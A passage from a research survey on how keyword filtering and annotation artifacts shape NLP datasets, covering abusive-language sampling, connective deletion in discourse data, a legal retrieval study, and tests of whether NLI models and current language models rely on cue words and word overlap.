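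Some of the remaining success may come from how few people wrote the tweets. Two accounts wrote over 70% of the sexist tweets, and one wrote 99% of the racist ones, so a classifier could learn their style or favorite subjects. Little of what fastText learned from these tweets helped on the other five datasets, where it scored between 53 and 62. By comparison, it scored about 85 when trained on one of the two largest nearly random datasets and tested on the other.

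### The same search on two websites

The six datasets also differ in their websites, sizes and definitions of abuse, and any of these could affect the scores. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, therefore applied both sampling methods to each of two large labeled collections, one from Wikipedia's discussion pages and one from the commenting platform Civil Comments. From each, they drew random samples of 20,000 posts and equally large samples of posts containing topic words such as "immigration", "muslim" and "feminism". For Civil Comments, they also searched for the single word "Trump". The last column of the table shows the average of their F1 scores for abusive and harmless posts, to match the measure that Wiegand and colleagues used.

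| Source | Sample | Share abusive | F1, abusive posts | F1, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | random | 9.5% | 65.6 | 81.4 |
| Wikipedia | topic words | 6.2% | 52.0 | 74.8 |
| Civil Comments | random | 8.1% | 33.7 | 64.9 |
| Civil Comments | topic words | 9.3% | 28.9 | 62.2 |
| Civil Comments | "Trump" | 13.6% | 38.9 | 66.3 |

Razo and Kübler conclude that the source of the text can matter more than the sampling method. They estimate the difference between the methods at about 1%. That is too low for the abusive posts, where the topic words lowered the score by 14 points on Wikipedia and 5 on Civil Comments. Their conclusion still holds, because the two random samples differ by 32 points.

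This doesn't contradict the finding about football, because Razo and Kübler measured how hard each sample was for a classifier trained on the same kind of sample. They didn't test whether the classifier had learned the topics or how well it would classify other posts.

Razo and Kübler's experiment is the closest of these cases to filtering an NLI dataset, because they searched posts that already had labels. The same word list lowered the share of abusive posts in one pool and raised it in the other, so the effect of a list on the majority baseline can't be predicted from the list alone. The filter also made abuse harder to detect in both pools, perhaps partly because it made abusive words a weaker cue. In the random Wikipedia sample, 64% of abusive posts and 15% of harmless ones contained a word from a hand-checked list of abusive words, compared with 65% and 25% in the topic sample. The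 search may partly have selected for length, since long posts are more likely to contain both a topic word and an abusive word, but Razo and Kübler don't report how long the posts were.

### When the search terms are the cue

Searching for slurs affects a dataset differently from searching for topics. In *Hidden behind the obvious*, Yin and Zubiaga (2022) counted how many posts in three datasets contain at least one word from two long lists of slurs and swear words. In Davidson and colleagues' dataset, which *Web(er) of Hate* classes as keyword-based, all but 220 of the 24,783 tweets contain a listed word, compared with 32% in Founta and colleagues' nearly random dataset.

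A tweet with a listed word is about equally likely to be labeled abusive or offensive in both datasets (84% and 83%). But a rule that flags every such tweet is far more useful in Founta and colleagues' nearly random dataset. Based on the published counts, the rule would correctly classify 89% of the tweets there, 21 points above the majority baseline. It would correctly classify 84% of Davidson and colleagues' tweets, only half a point above the baseline, because nearly all of them contain a listed word.

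So when a filter consists entirely of cue words, knowing that an item contains one of them can be useless for predicting its label. Which word it contains can still matter, as with "never" and "sometimes" in the invented NLI example. The filter also removes nearly all the ordinary cases. Only 171 tweets in Davidson and colleagues' dataset are harmless and contain no listed words, so a classifier trained on the dataset learns very little about everyday tweets.

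### Newer comparisons with random samples

In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested hate-speech detectors on 240,000 random tweets from a single day in 2022. The detectors' average precision, which measures how well they rank hateful posts above others, was 40% on existing academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. This gap overstates the effect of how the academic data were collected, because average precision falls when the target is rare, and only 0.7% of the random tweets were hateful. Still, they found that the groups most often attacked in the random tweets were not the ones that academic datasets emphasize, as one would expect if people had searched for the kinds of hate they already had in mind.

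Koch, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *GENDIS*, because the same annotators labeled keyword and random samples from the same source. For each of India, Kenya and Nigeria, they took 1,500 YouTube comments containing a word from a list of gender-related words, 1,500 random comments and 200 with no word from the list. They took at most 20 comments per listed word so that common words wouldn't dominate. Annotators decided whether each comment referred to gender and, if so, whether its attitude was negative, positive or neutral. About 66% of the keyword comments referred to gender, compared with 30% of the random ones.

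The keywords made little difference to how well the best models could detect a reference to gender. OpenAI's gpt-5.4 had an F1 of 0.84 both on all 9,600 comments and on the random ones alone. Its F1 for classifying the attitude, however, fell from 0.64 on the full set to 0.53 on the random comments. The difference between keyword and random comments is probably larger, since the full set includes the random ones. The score of SetFit, a small classifier trained on comments from the same dataset, fell only from 0.67 to 0.64.

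The mix of labels may explain part of the drop. Among comments about gender where the annotators agreed on the attitude, 46% were negative in the full set but only 18% in the random sample. A model that labels too many comments as hostile makes fewer mistakes when hostile comments are common.

### Deleting the keyword

If a keyword gives away the answer, researchers can delete it after the search. In 2002, Marcu and Echihabi proposed a way to do this for discourse relations, the logical links between two pieces of text, such as contrast or explanation. Connectives like "but" and "because" often signal these relations, so they can be used to collect training data without human annotators. Marcu and Echihabi's program searched for connectives that signal only one relation, recorded that relation as the label and deleted the connective. Two clauses joined by "but", for example, became an example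 of contrast. The goal was to train a classifier for text that never had a connective. On test items made the same way, their classifier chose correctly among six options 49.7% of the time.

Sporleder and Lascarides (2008), in *Using automatically labelled examples to classify rhetorical relations*, tested whether classifiers trained on examples with the connective deleted could identify relations in text that never had a clear connective. They trained two classifiers on about 72,000 examples of five relations, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. On other examples with a deleted connective, one classifier scored 61% and the other 42%. On 1,051 hand-labeled examples of such text, both dropped to about 26%.

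Sporleder, in *Manually vs. Automatically Labelled Data in Discourse Relation Classification* (2007), gives these figures and some reasons for the drop. Only 2% of a hand-checked sample contained an error, so bad labels were not the main problem. The better classifier reached 40% after training on 500 hand-labeled examples, and training on fewer than 140 of them worked as well as training on the 72,000 automatically labeled ones. Texts with and without a clear connective also differed in ways that had little to do with meaning. When a connective signaled "continuation", the relation nearly always linked two separate sentences, so the classifier learned never to choose continuation within a sentence, even though this was common in text without a clear connective.

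Deleting the word can also change the right answer. In *What Causes the Failure of Explicit to Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition?*, Liu, Wan and Strube (2024) had two trained students label 100 examples with the connective removed, and 37 got a different relation from the original. In one, a bank's stock plummeted, and "then" its management recommended suspending dividends. "Then" makes this a sequence in time, but without it a reader is more likely to see cause and effect. Some of the 37 changes may be ordinary disagreement between annotators. But the researchers also trained a classifier on text without connectives, and adding a connective changed its prediction for about 30% of the examples that had originally contained one. For examples that never had one, adding a connective that annotators had suggested changed only about 5% of predictions. Writers may tend to use a connective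 where the relation would otherwise be unclear.

Sporleder tried to make the automatically labeled data more useful by selecting the examples that looked most like the hand-labeled ones. Adding 525 of these to an equal number of hand-labeled examples lowered accuracy from 40% to 35%. Adding 525 random automatically labeled examples lowered it to 38%, so the selection didn't help.

TRAM leaves connectives such as "before" and "until" in place, so it avoids the problem of changed labels. But like the discourse data, it has no items that express time without a listed word, except where a listed word has another meaning. The drop from 61% to 26% gives reason to doubt that a model's score on one kind of item carries over to the other, although current models were trained on far more text than these classifiers.

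### What the lawyers missed

Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, measured how much a keyword search can miss. Two lawyers preparing the defense in a large corporate lawsuit had about 40,000 documents in an IBM search system. They wrote requests for information, and two paralegals turned these into searches, revising them until the lawyers were satisfied that the searches had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. To check, Blair and Maron sampled the documents that the searches had not found and had the lawyers judge them without knowing where they came from.

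Across 40 requests, an average of 79% of the documents found were relevant, but the searches found at most 20% of the relevant documents. The lawyers could not easily notice this because they saw only the documents the search returned, most of which were useful. Similarly, a benchmark designer who reads a sample of the kept set can estimate how many of the kept items need the intended skill, but learns nothing about the items the filter left out.

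The missing documents differed systematically from those the searches found. One request was about an accident, and the searches used that word. Critics of what had happened called it an "accident", but those involved, and perhaps to blame, preferred phrases like "unfortunate situation" or "difficulty". The minutes of one meeting began with someone saying that everyone knew why they were there. For another request, the paralegals had used three key terms, and Blair and Maron later found 26 more that led to relevant documents.

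The 20% figure probably overstates the problem for benchmarks. The paralegals often required four or five terms to appear together, because a single term could return thousands of documents. Each added term excluded some relevant documents. A benchmark's filter usually requires only one match, so it should find more of the relevant items but also more irrelevant ones.

Even so, a long keyword list can miss much of the relevant text. Koch and colleagues used the AI model Grok 4 to expand their lists, had three people from each country review them, and ended up with 1,530 entries. Judging from their published totals, between 19% and 26% of the comments without any listed word still referred to gender, not far below the 30% in the random sample.

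The experiment on Obamacare keywords, described earlier, shows that such lists also depend heavily on who writes them. King and colleagues found much the same with the Boston Marathon bombings, where 59% of the words appeared on only one person's list. They also point out that word choice can reveal an opinion. Supporters of gay marriage often call it "marriage equality", and some opponents of late-term abortion call it "partial-birth abortion", so a list that includes one side's term but not the other's would favor that side.

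Their solution is to have a computer suggest keywords. Classifiers are trained to distinguish a set of known relevant documents from a larger collection. The program then looks for words typical of the documents in the collection that the classifiers wrongly assigned to the known set, and a person chooses among them. In a test on tweets about the bombings, with no person choosing, the program's suggestions included "prayforboston", "fbi" and "arrest", but it put "tsarnaev", the bombers' surname, on the list of words for unrelated tweets.

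### Filtering data that already has labels

Waseem and Hovy searched for tweets before anyone had labeled them, and Marcu and Echihabi used their search to assign the labels. A filter for SNLI or MNLI searches items that already have labels, so many of its effects are easy to measure. A short program could compare the labels in the pool and the kept set for every word, whereas Wiegand and colleagues had to collect and check new tweets to find out that most tweets about football are harmless, and Blair and Maron's study took six months and cost almost half a million dollars. The program couldn't measure how many relevant items the filter missed, because nobody has recorded which items need reasoning about time.

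TRAM's NLI filter is also much less selective. A search that keeps one tweet in 10,000 makes each search term 10,000 times as common, while TRAM's filter made each listed word only about 3.5 times as common. Associations between labels and unlisted words also have less room to change. For the share of abusive tweets among those that mention football to rise from 5% to nearly 100%, a search has to discard about 95% of the tweets that mention football. If it kept 29% of them, the fraction of its pool that TRAM's filter kept, the share could rise to at most 17%. Each NLI label starts at about a third of the items, so its share could still shift a lot, but only if the filter happened to discard mostly items with the other labels.

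The NLI cues are harder to dilute, though. "Football" doesn't predict abuse in random tweets, so Wiegand and colleagues suggest diluting such cues by adding random tweets that contain the same words. This wouldn't work for a listed word such as "never" in a filtered NLI benchmark, because the pool has no more hypotheses with that word, and someone would have to write new entailed and neutral ones.

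## Do models rely on these cues, and do current ones still?

In MNLI, the word "never" predicts contradiction whether or not a particular model uses it. Researchers can test whether a model relies on a cue by giving it items where the cue points to the wrong answer, or by deleting the words a person would need and leaving the cue in place. Such tests suggest that the NLI models of 2018 and 2019 relied heavily on shortcuts. Current language models can still use the same cues, but they also do well on simple items that lack them.

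### Easy and hard items

Gururangan and colleagues called a test item easy if fastText had labeled it correctly from the hypothesis alone, and hard otherwise. They then trained three strong NLI models on the full training sets, with both sentences of every item, and scored them separately on the easy and hard items. The MNLI scores in the table are for the matched test set.

| Model | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MNLI, easy | MNLI, hard |
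|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 92.4% | 69.4% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 92.6% | 71.3% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 93.4% | 72.7% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

DIIN, the best of the three models, scored 20.7 points lower on SNLI's hard items than on its easy ones, and the gap on MNLI was 23.5 points. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the models relied heavily on artifacts in the hypothesis.

The gap doesn't show how heavily DIIN relies on these cues, though. A model that had learned only what fastText learned would get every hard item wrong, so DIIN must have got a lot from the premises. Hard items may also be difficult for other reasons. If a hypothesis looks nothing like the usual ones for its label, the worker may have had an unusual idea, or the label may be wrong.

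*Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) avoids this by pairing SNLI's easy and hard hypotheses with premises that contain no useful information. RoBERTa still scored 23.3 points higher on the easy ones, and it scored below chance on the hard ones. One would expect this from a model that follows the cues, because in hard items they tend to point to the wrong label. RoBERTa seemed to respond to modifiers, among other things. A system that answers questions about pictures of the premise scored close to chance on the hard hypotheses, although it tended to label a hypothesis neutral if it mentioned an intention, such as "trying to escape".

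### Word overlap

The split into easy and hard items covers only cues in the hypothesis. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested a shortcut that needs both sentences: assuming that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. This gives the right answer when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong one when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge".

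McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 MNLI training items that fit the shortcut and 261 that contradict it, so it gives the right label for 89% of them. Of the 261 exceptions, 133 have a negation only in the premise, as when the premise is "I don't care" and the hypothesis is "I care". A model could handle those with a second shortcut and still keep the first.

Their test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), has 30,000 items made from templates. It covers three versions of the rule:

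- **Lexical overlap:** the hypothesis uses words from the premise in any order.
- **Subsequence:** the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise. "The doctor near the actor danced" contains "the actor danced" but doesn't entail it.
- **Constituent:** the hypothesis is a complete clause of the premise. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" doesn't entail "The artist slept".

For each version, the rule gives the right answer on items from five templates and the wrong answer on items from five others, with 1,000 items per template. McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that make sense in any combination, so a model could not reject a hypothesis because it was implausible. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, and guessing would score 50%.

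They tested four models trained on MNLI. The last three columns of the table show the items where the rule fails.

| Model | MNLI | HANS, entailed (average) | Not entailed, overlap | Not entailed, subsequence | Not entailed, constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA (another name for DAM) | 72% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 95% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 97% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

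All four models scored close to 100% on the entailed items and close to 0% on the others, as a model that always answered "entailment" would. BERT averaged about 55% across HANS. Among the non-entailed items, it did best on those with "if" and similar words, where it was right about half the time, but it always answered that sentences like "The senators mentioned the artist" entail "The artist mentioned the senators".

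HANS is hard for people too. Workers on Mechanical Turk averaged 76%, even after McCoy and colleagues discarded 105 of 200 participants for missing simple control questions. Three linguists averaged 97%. But the workers were about equally accurate on entailed items (75%) and non-entailed items (77%), so their mistakes did not come from following the rule. The models' mistakes nearly all went in one direction, and that pattern is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the gap between easy and hard items. *UNMASK* (2026) reports a similar result for BERT, which scored 9.5% on the overlap items that are not entailed, though this score varied a lot between training runs.

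McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new items from the HANS templates to MNLI's training set, an increase of about 8%, and BERT and ESIM then scored at least 99% on all six parts of HANS. Both models could therefore learn not to rely on the rule, but MNLI alone contained too few counterexamples to teach them this.

The improvement did not always carry over to other kinds of sentences. When the only passive premises in the added training items were ones that did not entail their hypotheses, BERT got every entailed passive wrong. It had apparently learned a new shortcut, treating a passive premise as a sign of non-entailment. On a separate set of short sentences comparing two things, the added items raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs from 28% to 73%, but on longer sentences of the same kind, accuracy rose only from 26% to 33%.

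A hypothesis-only baseline cannot detect word overlap between premise and hypothesis, because it never sees the premise. In one of TRAM's sample items, about a woman who would have consulted the narrator "this morning", the hypothesis repeats much of the premise, and the label is entailment. A model could get it right from the overlap alone, without understanding time or "would have".

### Removing the nouns

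Another test is to delete words that a human reader would need. Without its nouns, the item about the bamboo sticks becomes "A selling talking to two on a" and "A is not taking for any of her". Nobody could say whether the second sentence follows from the first, but the "not" is still there. If a model still answers correctly, it must be using something other than the intended reasoning.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did this in November 2026 with eight large language models, none of which they fine-tuned on the task. For comparison, they tested older models that they had fine-tuned, including RoBERTa. Its accuracy on MNLI fell from 87.8% to 72.8% when they removed the nouns from the test items. When they removed the nouns from its training items instead, it scored 85.8% on intact test items.

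Because the systems start from different scores, they report the share of its above-chance performance that each one keeps:

R = 100 × (score after removal − chance) / (original score − chance)

For RoBERTa on MNLI, where chance is 33.3%, R is 100 × (72.8 − 33.3) / (87.8 − 33.3), or about 72. An R of 100 means removing the words did not change accuracy, and 0 means accuracy fell to chance.

Damaged text also makes language models favor one answer. Without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the MNLI items, compared with 52% normally. Measured by raw accuracy, it kept only 22% of its above-chance performance (R). Where a model's scores for each possible answer were available, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this by subtracting each answer's average score over all items and then choosing the answer with the highest adjusted score. This raised DeepSeek's R to 49%.

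They compared MNLI with ANLI, a later dataset whose writers tried to fool strong models. The table shows R without nouns. The ANLI figures are averages over its three parts.

| System | MNLI, original accuracy | R on MNLI | R on ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 87.8% | 72% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70% | 19% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68% | 14% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63% | 29% |
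| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49% | 25% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 47% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 71.8% | 43% | 38% |

The systems that answer directly kept 36% to 72% on MNLI and 14% to 29% on ANLI. Size made little difference, since the two OLMo models had nearly the same R on MNLI. Shuffling the words had a similar effect to removing the nouns. The four models with downloadable weights (the OLMo models, Qwen and Muse Glimmer) kept 32% to 52% on MNLI and 2% to 18% on ANLI.

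Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept almost as much on ANLI as on MNLI. This is weak evidence that reasoning models in general behave differently, because it comes from one model tested on 400 items per task, with no correction for favoring one answer.

MNLI and ANLI also differ in content, so the contrast between them does not by itself prove that models use shortcuts. Much of ANLI is about facts in Wikipedia passages. With the numbers removed, the four downloadable models kept at least 96% of their above-chance performance on MNLI but only 65% to 71% on ANLI. Nouns may likewise matter more in ANLI because more of its questions are about particular people and places.

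### Memorised items or shortcuts?

MNLI has been on the internet since 2017, so a language model might reproduce an item's memorized label even when the nouns are removed. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of this in several ways.

The OLMo models' developers publish their training data, so researchers can search it for test items. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis checked whether sequences of 13 words from each item appeared in the data for the previous version, OLMo 2. They found matches for 21% of MNLI's premises, compared with 72% and 71% for the first two parts of ANLI. In both datasets, they found matches for only 1% to 4% of long hypotheses. The models kept much less of their performance on ANLI than on MNLI, which is the opposite of what should have happened if having seen the text helped.

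They also compared items whose premises they had found with items whose premises they had not. Four models, four test sets and five ways of damaging the text gave 80 comparisons. Only 7 showed a reliable difference, in mixed directions, and chance alone would produce about 4. The search finds only exact copies, so it would miss paraphrased or reformatted items. Outsiders also cannot run it on proprietary models such as GPT-4o.

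The shortcut explanation instead predicts that removing nouns should reduce accuracy less on easy items than on hard ones, because models can use cues in the hypothesis. To test this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained their own simple hypothesis-only classifier, which scored 54.3% on MNLI, and used it to split the items into easy and hard. For OLMo 3 32B, the drop in accuracy was smaller on easy items than on hard ones, by 7.5 points when nouns were removed, 10.2 points when the words were shuffled, and 18.1 points when the premise was removed. OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3.8-27B showed the same pattern, though for Qwen the difference without nouns was only 2 points.

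The other models mostly did not show the predicted difference. With nouns removed, GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on easy items than on hard ones, the opposite of the prediction. DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed the expected difference only when the premise was missing, and Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 showed no reliable difference. These four models run on companies' servers and their training data are unknown, so they may have memorised parts of MNLI. They may also use cues that a simple hypothesis-only classifier cannot pick up, such as overlap between the premise and the hypothesis.

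### New items with and without cues

To rule out memorization, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made 368 new items. The premises came from Wikipedia text written after September 1, 2026, too late for any of the models to have seen. Two other language models, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, wrote hypotheses in two styles. The first style followed MNLI's instructions, with some of its items as examples. The instructions for the second ruled out the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Fourteen volunteers labeled the results without knowing the intended answers, and only items on which they agreed with the intended label were kept. This left 168 items in the first style and 148 in the second. The remaining 52 items pair old and new versions of Wikipedia sentences.

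The instructions worked, since a hypothesis-only classifier trained on MNLI scored 65.5% on the items in MNLI's style and 41.9% on the others. The first score is higher than the classifier's score on MNLI itself, which fits Proebsting and Poliak's finding that language models write hypotheses with stronger cues than people do. The second is slightly above the 33.3% expected from guessing, so some weak cues may remain in those items.

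| Model | Accuracy, no cues, intact | R without nouns, MNLI style | R without nouns, no cues | R with only nouns and verbs, MNLI style | R with only nouns and verbs, no cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | 98.0% | 75% | 57% | 50% | 62% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 94.6% | 73% | 54% | 59% | 74% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97.3% | 72% | 47% | 49% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 94.6% | 60% | 51% | 56% | 69% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 98.0% | 54% | 45% | 50% | 68% |
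| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.6% | 53% | 49% | 46% | 70% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 93.2% | 52% | 37% | 42% | 68% |
| Grok 4.7 | 93.9% | 50% | 42% | not tested | not tested |

When the nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items. They could not have seen these items before, so memorization can't explain the result. The effect ranged from 25 points for Qwen to 4 points for DeepSeek, or only about six items. But within the MNLI-style items, every model lost 11 to 28 points less on easy items than on hard ones, and the difference was reliable for seven of the eight. So the company-run models can use these cues too, even though most of them showed no such effect on MNLI itself.

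The pattern reversed when only nouns and verbs were left. This removes function words, small grammatical words such as "not" and "no", which carry many of MNLI's cues. All seven models tested this way kept more of their performance on the items without cues. On MNLI, the three models that had done better on easy items when nouns were removed now lost 2.3 to 4.4 points more on easy items than on hard ones. If the MNLI-style items were just easier in general, they should have kept their advantage.

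The reversal is weaker evidence of a shortcut than the result without nouns, however, because deleting "not" can change the right answer. With only nouns and verbs, the hypothesis about the bamboo sticks becomes "woman is taking money sticks", which seems to follow from a premise about a woman selling them, so a careful reader would get it wrong too. The hypotheses without cues were also longer, so they may have kept more nouns and verbs.

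Scores for other word classes are ambiguous in the same way, but they matter for a benchmark built with time words. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis kept adverbs as well as nouns and verbs, the R of the four downloadable models rose by 19 to 24 points on MNLI and by 1 to 5 points on ANLI. Adverbs normally include "not", "never", "always", "sometimes", "still" and "just", and TRAM's NLI list contains all of these except "not". So a filter for such words selects from a class that MNLI's answers depend on unusually heavily, either because the words act as cues or because of what they mean.

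The new test has other limits. Most items got a label from only one volunteer, and none of the volunteers was a native English speaker. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used one prompt for each task, and all the text was in English.

They also point out that a model can do well without a shortcut even when part of an item is removed. On 1,519 yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical test, five models kept between 64% and 89% of their above-chance performance when the evidence was missing. The wording of the questions gave almost no clue to the answers, so the models probably already knew them. Prior knowledge may also help on ANLI, where GPT-4o kept 37% of its above-chance performance when it saw only the hypothesis, compared with 26% on MNLI.

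### Other tests of current models

Models that are prompted rather than fine-tuned on a benchmark have less opportunity to learn its patterns, but some still do surprisingly well with only the hypothesis. OLMo 3 32B kept 39% of its above-chance performance on MNLI this way, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 55%. fastText scored about the same after training on all of MNLI's hypotheses. On *SEA-NLI*, however, two models did worse than guessing when given only the hypotheses. One of them, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, scored 77% to 87% with both sentences.

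Sun, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*, tested whether word overlap still affects current models. They picked 3,000 MNLI items with high overlap, a third for each label. GPT-5.1 answered "entailment" for 43.1% of them and "neutral" for only 21.4%. For low-overlap items, it answered "neutral" slightly too often, at 37.2%. Wrong labels in the data may explain some of this. Most high-overlap items in MNLI are entailments, so a balanced sample takes an unusually large share of the few with other labels, and those are probably mislabeled more often.

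The three models that Sun and colleagues tested scored between 65.5% and 76.2% on HANS. The best, Qwen3-235B, beat BERT by about 21 points on HANS but by only about 2 points on MNLI, where it scored 86.3%. Two models can therefore reach nearly the same MNLI score in very different ways.

Sun and colleagues then wrote items with five features that all push a model towards "entailment", including high overlap, a short hypothesis and a word like "might". Claude Opus 4.7 scored 61.1% on these and GPT-5.1 scored 55.8%. Letting them reason first added about 2 points to Claude's score and about 1 point to GPT-5.1's. When each item had just three of the five features, both models scored above 80% with reasoning.

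The labels make the low scores hard to interpret. In the neutral items, someone with a name like Alex has a job that mostly men do, and the hypothesis says "he" might have done the same thing as Alex. The label is neutral because Alex could be a woman, but many readers would assume that "he" is Alex. A model that always made this assumption and made no other mistakes would score 67%. The models also made many mistakes on contradictions, so this assumption cannot explain all their errors.

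*Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that prompted models did better on metaphor NLI datasets whose sentence pairs overlapped more, but those datasets may also differ in difficulty for other reasons.

The best evidence outside NLI that bears on TRAM's story task comes from HellaSwag, a benchmark where a model picks the right continuation of a short text from four options. People wrote the right continuations, and the original GPT wrote the wrong ones. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) deleted the text and left only the options. On average, about 68% of the models' answers stayed the same, and all ten models they compared got the same 18% of the items right. When a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model saw all the options together, it chose correctly 92% of the time with the text and 70% without it.

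Memory is probably not the main reason here either, since many of the unchanged answers were wrong. An automatic check found that 85% of the items had at least one highly implausible wrong option, such as a car seat made of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl". GPT-2 wrote most of the wrong endings in TRAM's story task, so current models may be able to reject some of those without the story too. But HellaSwag's designers, unlike TRAM's, chose wrong endings to fool the models of the time, so different cues may reveal the wrong endings in the two sets.

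### Using a cue and needing it

On intact items, all eight models that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested scored between 98% and 100% with MNLI's usual cues and between 93% and 98% without them. So the models seldom need the cues when they have both sentences, though they can use them when little else is left. BERT in 2019 seems to have needed its shortcut, word overlap, because it failed almost completely on the HANS items where overlap gave the wrong answer.

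A weakness of this comparison is that the new items are easy. A model might reason correctly when the answer is clear but rely on cues when it isn't, and items that nearly every model gets right would not show this.

A model can process a negation and still answer wrongly because it also uses a shortcut. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) examined models that completed "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". The "not" did make "bird" less likely, but certain attention modules, which carry information from one word to another, made it more likely regardless. Switching off some of these modules largely restored the expected behavior.

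Right answers are harder to interpret. For *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger gave 12 models the answer options from three multiple-choice tests without the questions. GPT-5 got 55.7% on grade-school science. Accuracy on that test was much higher with the questions, so the options alone cannot account for most models' scores. But on a graduate-level test, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command-R did about as well without the questions as with them when they answered immediately, so they may have depended on cues in the options. The questions helped them noticeably more when they reasoned first.

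*BenchMarker* (2026) found that models do much better on multiple-choice items that they can also answer from the options alone, but this link doesn't prove that cues are responsible. Accuracy was slightly lower on items where the method of answering looked like a real shortcut than on the rest. Many of the items that models can answer from the options may simply be easy, because a model that knows the subject can tell which option is likely to be true.

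## Does a high cue-only score show that a benchmark is invalid?

A high cue-only score shows that one part of each item helps predict the label. Researchers disagree about whether that is a fault in itself, since a careful reader also needs some of the predictive words. Even if the data have a serious fault, a model that sees the whole item may not be exploiting it.

### Should any single word predict the label?

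Gardner and colleagues take the strictest view. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature of the input, such as the presence of a word, gives any information about the label. They hold that every language-understanding task should meet this condition. In NLI, hypotheses containing "never" would have to be split equally among entailment, neutral and contradiction, as would those containing "sleeping", "outdoors" or any other word. They count any uneven split as spurious, whatever caused it.

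Gardner and colleagues' main example is the word "amazing" in movie reviews. Most real reviews that contain it are positive, and they agree that a program for sorting reviews should use this. But a competent reader knows that the word can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, and so reads the rest. They argue that if a model can skip that step, its score depends on how often reviewers use the word and is poor evidence of understanding. They object to the correlation in a test but accept that it may be useful elsewhere.

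To find such correlations, they use the z statistic described earlier, which takes into account both how skewed a word is and how often it occurs. In the SNLI counts of Poliak and colleagues, "sleeping" occurs 108 times, 88% of them in contradictions, where chance would give a third:

z = (0.88 − 0.333) / √(0.333 × 0.667 / 108) ≈ 12

"Win" has the same share of neutral hypotheses but occurs only 16 times, so its z is about 4.6. Gardner and colleagues tested about 28,000 words. To keep chance findings rare, they divided their 1% significance level by the number of words, which gives a z threshold of about 4.96. "Sleeping" is well above the threshold and "win" is just below it, although the two words have almost the same PMI with their labels.

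A significant correlation can still be tiny. Gardner and colleagues' simplified model has two labels, and writers discard an item with probability r if it combines a particular word with one of those labels. A word with n occurrences then has z = r√n / (2 − r). If writers discard one such item in ten, the word ends up with the other label 52.6% of the time, and z passes the threshold after about 8,900 occurrences. Guessing from this word would beat a coin toss by less than three percentage points. Gardner and colleagues accept that larger datasets will show more artifacts, and they found many fewer in a random 24% of SNLI than in the whole. The number of significant words is therefore a poor way to compare a pool with a keyword-filtered subset. The filter discards many occurrences of the unlisted words, so some of them will drop below the threshold even if they predict the label as well as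 before.

Weak correlations seem to influence models. Gardner and colleagues gave ALBERT, a pretrained network fine-tuned on SNLI, inputs of one word and an empty second sentence. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. The model gave the label a higher probability for the high-z words, by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. They point out that nobody writes one-word items, so the model may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

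Gardner and colleagues also make an exception to their own rule. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", the phrase "with forks" belongs to the verb, while in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", "with meatballs" belongs to the noun. A phrase that starts with "of" nearly always belongs to the noun when the verb is "have". They don't call this an artifact, because English grammar leaves almost no choice. They had to use their knowledge of English to make that exception, since the counts alone don't distinguish an artifact from a pattern that grammar produces.

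### Informative words and irrelevant words

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, argues that any useful definition of a spurious correlation requires such knowledge. Suppose that reviewers like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive review. In "the pizza was amazing", changing "pizza" to "movie" doesn't change the sentiment, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. Both words are informative, meaning that their presence changes the probability of the label. But the label is invariant to "pizza", meaning that replacing the word doesn't change the right answer. Eisenstein thinks data cleaning should focus on informative words to which the label is invariant. These correlations are also the least reliable, since it is easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who use "amazing" as a criticism.

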